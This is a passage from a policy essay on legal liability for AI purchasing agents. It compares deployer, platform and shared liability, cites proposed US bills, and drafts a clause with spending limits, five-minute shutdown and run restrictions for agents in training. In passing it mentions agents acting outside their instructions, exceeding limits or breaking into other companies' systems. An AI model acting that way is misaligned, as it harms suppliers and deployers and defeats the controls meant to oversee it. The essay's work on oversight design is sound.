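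If the contract makes the platform pay for losses when the agent breaches the manufacturer's profile, the manufacturer has a reason to list suppliers narrowly, which deployers would otherwise avoid. If the profile allows "industrial goods from any reputable supplier", almost nothing the agent does will be a breach, so the manufacturer will bear most of the losses itself. If it lists 12 suppliers, the platform has to pay when the agent orders from a thirteenth. However, a small workshop that signs up online usually has to accept the platform's terms as they are.

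Some lawmakers want to restrict such terms. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would make contract terms unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably limited liability, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act of 1977 similarly prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and lets it exclude liability for other losses caused by its negligence only where that is reasonable.

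A statute should let companies shift some liability by contract. A car manufacturer and a large platform can work out who should insure against which risk, and may agree to shift a risk in return for a lower price. If the manufacturer switches off the platform's spending control, the manufacturer should bear any resulting loss. But the statute should forbid contract terms that reduce what someone outside the contract can recover, or that make a small customer pay for the provider's own breach.

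### Deployer first, platform as gatekeeper, or shared liability

Making the deployer responsible first is simple. As the deployer, the manufacturer chooses the goal, gains from the purchases and appears on the orders, so a supplier or inspector knows whom to contact without tracing any software. British regulators take this approach in their joint statement. American contract law often leads to the same result because, according to Dickinson Wright, nearly every state has adopted a statute under which software can bind a company to a contract nobody reviewed.

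This approach works badly for small deployers. A two-person workshop may be unable to test a control or pay for the harm its agent causes. The law could let it comply by using an approved platform with low default limits, but the platform would then perform most of the duties.

If the platform is the gatekeeper, as a broker is in share trading, it can build a control once for thousands of workshops, and an authority has far fewer firms to inspect. But a platform may earn more when an agent does more work, so it would need some liability of its own to have the same incentive as a broker to set sensible limits. A platform also can't add up orders placed elsewhere, just as a payment provider can't.

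Gatekeepers can also block too much. Major US banks have stopped third-party agents from making transactions in customer accounts, according to a Reuters report cited by NDTV. This keeps out safe agents as well as dangerous ones. Senator Warner's bill on agents' access to platforms, introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), would limit such blocking by large online platforms. A platform with at least 50 million US customers would have to maintain an interface for agents to which its users had given limited authority that they could revoke (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). A gatekeeping law could similarly let a platform refuse an agent for breaching its recorded limits, but not merely for coming from a competitor.

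Self-hosted agents are a bigger problem for this approach. If the manufacturer runs an open-weight model on its own servers, there is no separate platform to block anything, and the model's developer can't switch it off. Deployers that want to exceed the limits would have a reason to host their own agents, so a gatekeeper rule could push the agents that most need controlling onto servers it doesn't cover.

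Shared liability with recourse lets an injured outsider recover the whole loss from any responsible firm, which can then recover the others' shares. Suppose an agent causes a supplier $600,000 of damage, and a court assigns 50% to the deployer, 30% to the platform and 20% to the model provider. The supplier can collect the full $600,000 from the platform, which can then claim $300,000 from the deployer and $120,000 from the model provider. The supplier doesn't have to choose the right defendant from several firms whose software worked together.

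But if the deployer is a workshop that can pay only $100,000, the platform bears $380,000, more than twice its own share. The law could divide the missing $200,000 between the two solvent firms in proportion to their fault, so that the platform bears $300,000 in total and the model provider $200,000. Under either rule, careful platforms would have to cover what their customers can't pay, and might refuse to serve small businesses. The firms would also spend money arguing about percentages of fault.

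The AI LEAD Act, proposed in the Senate in 2025, would protect deployers more. A deployer could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation, but could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Foreign developers would have to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. This would make them easier to sue, but wouldn't ensure that they had assets in the country to pay claimants.

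### A clause that divides the duties

A combination seems better than any of the three alone. The deployer would choose the figures, the platform would enforce those it can, and both would share liability to outsiders with the model provider:

> 1. The deployer shall set the limits in the mandate. The agent platform shall not run a purchasing agent without a complete mandate, and shall block any action through its systems that exceeds a limit.
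> 2. The platform shall end an agent's processes within five minutes of a request from the deployer or the market surveillance authority. If it fails, the authority may order the model provider to cut off that account.
> 3. Before supplying a model for use in agents, and after each change to it, the model provider shall give platforms and deployers its test results on how often the model acts outside its instructions.
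> 4. A deployer that runs an agent on its own systems shall also perform the platform's duties. It shall hold insurance of at least ten times the monthly sum in its mandate.
> 5. A developer that runs an agent in training or testing shall record which outside systems the agent may reach, how much computing it may use and when it must stop. It shall block everything else and keep a person on call who can end the run.
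> 6. An outsider that suffers loss because a firm breached these duties may recover the whole loss from any firm whose breach contributed to it. That firm may recover from the others in proportion to their responsibility. Solvent firms shall divide any shortfall in the same proportion.
> 7. No contract may reduce an outsider's claim under paragraph 6, or make a deployer whose corporate group has fewer than 50 employees pay for another firm's breach.
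> 8. Each firm shall keep records of its compliance for two years. The authority may inspect them, run its own tests and fine a firm that breaches its own duties.

The manufacturer would still enter a spending limit of $50,000 a month, but the platform would also be in breach if it let through a $60,000 order. If the manufacturer hosted the agent itself, it would need $500,000 of insurance. An insurer would want to see the agent's controls before covering it, so a self-hosted agent would get at least one outside check.

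The insurance requirement depends on insurers being willing to sell such policies. They have little experience of losses from agents, so they may charge a small workshop more than its agent saves. The multiple of ten is a guess, since an agent with a small budget can do great damage by breaking into another company's systems. A legislator could start with a lower multiple and raise it as insurers learn what these accidents cost.
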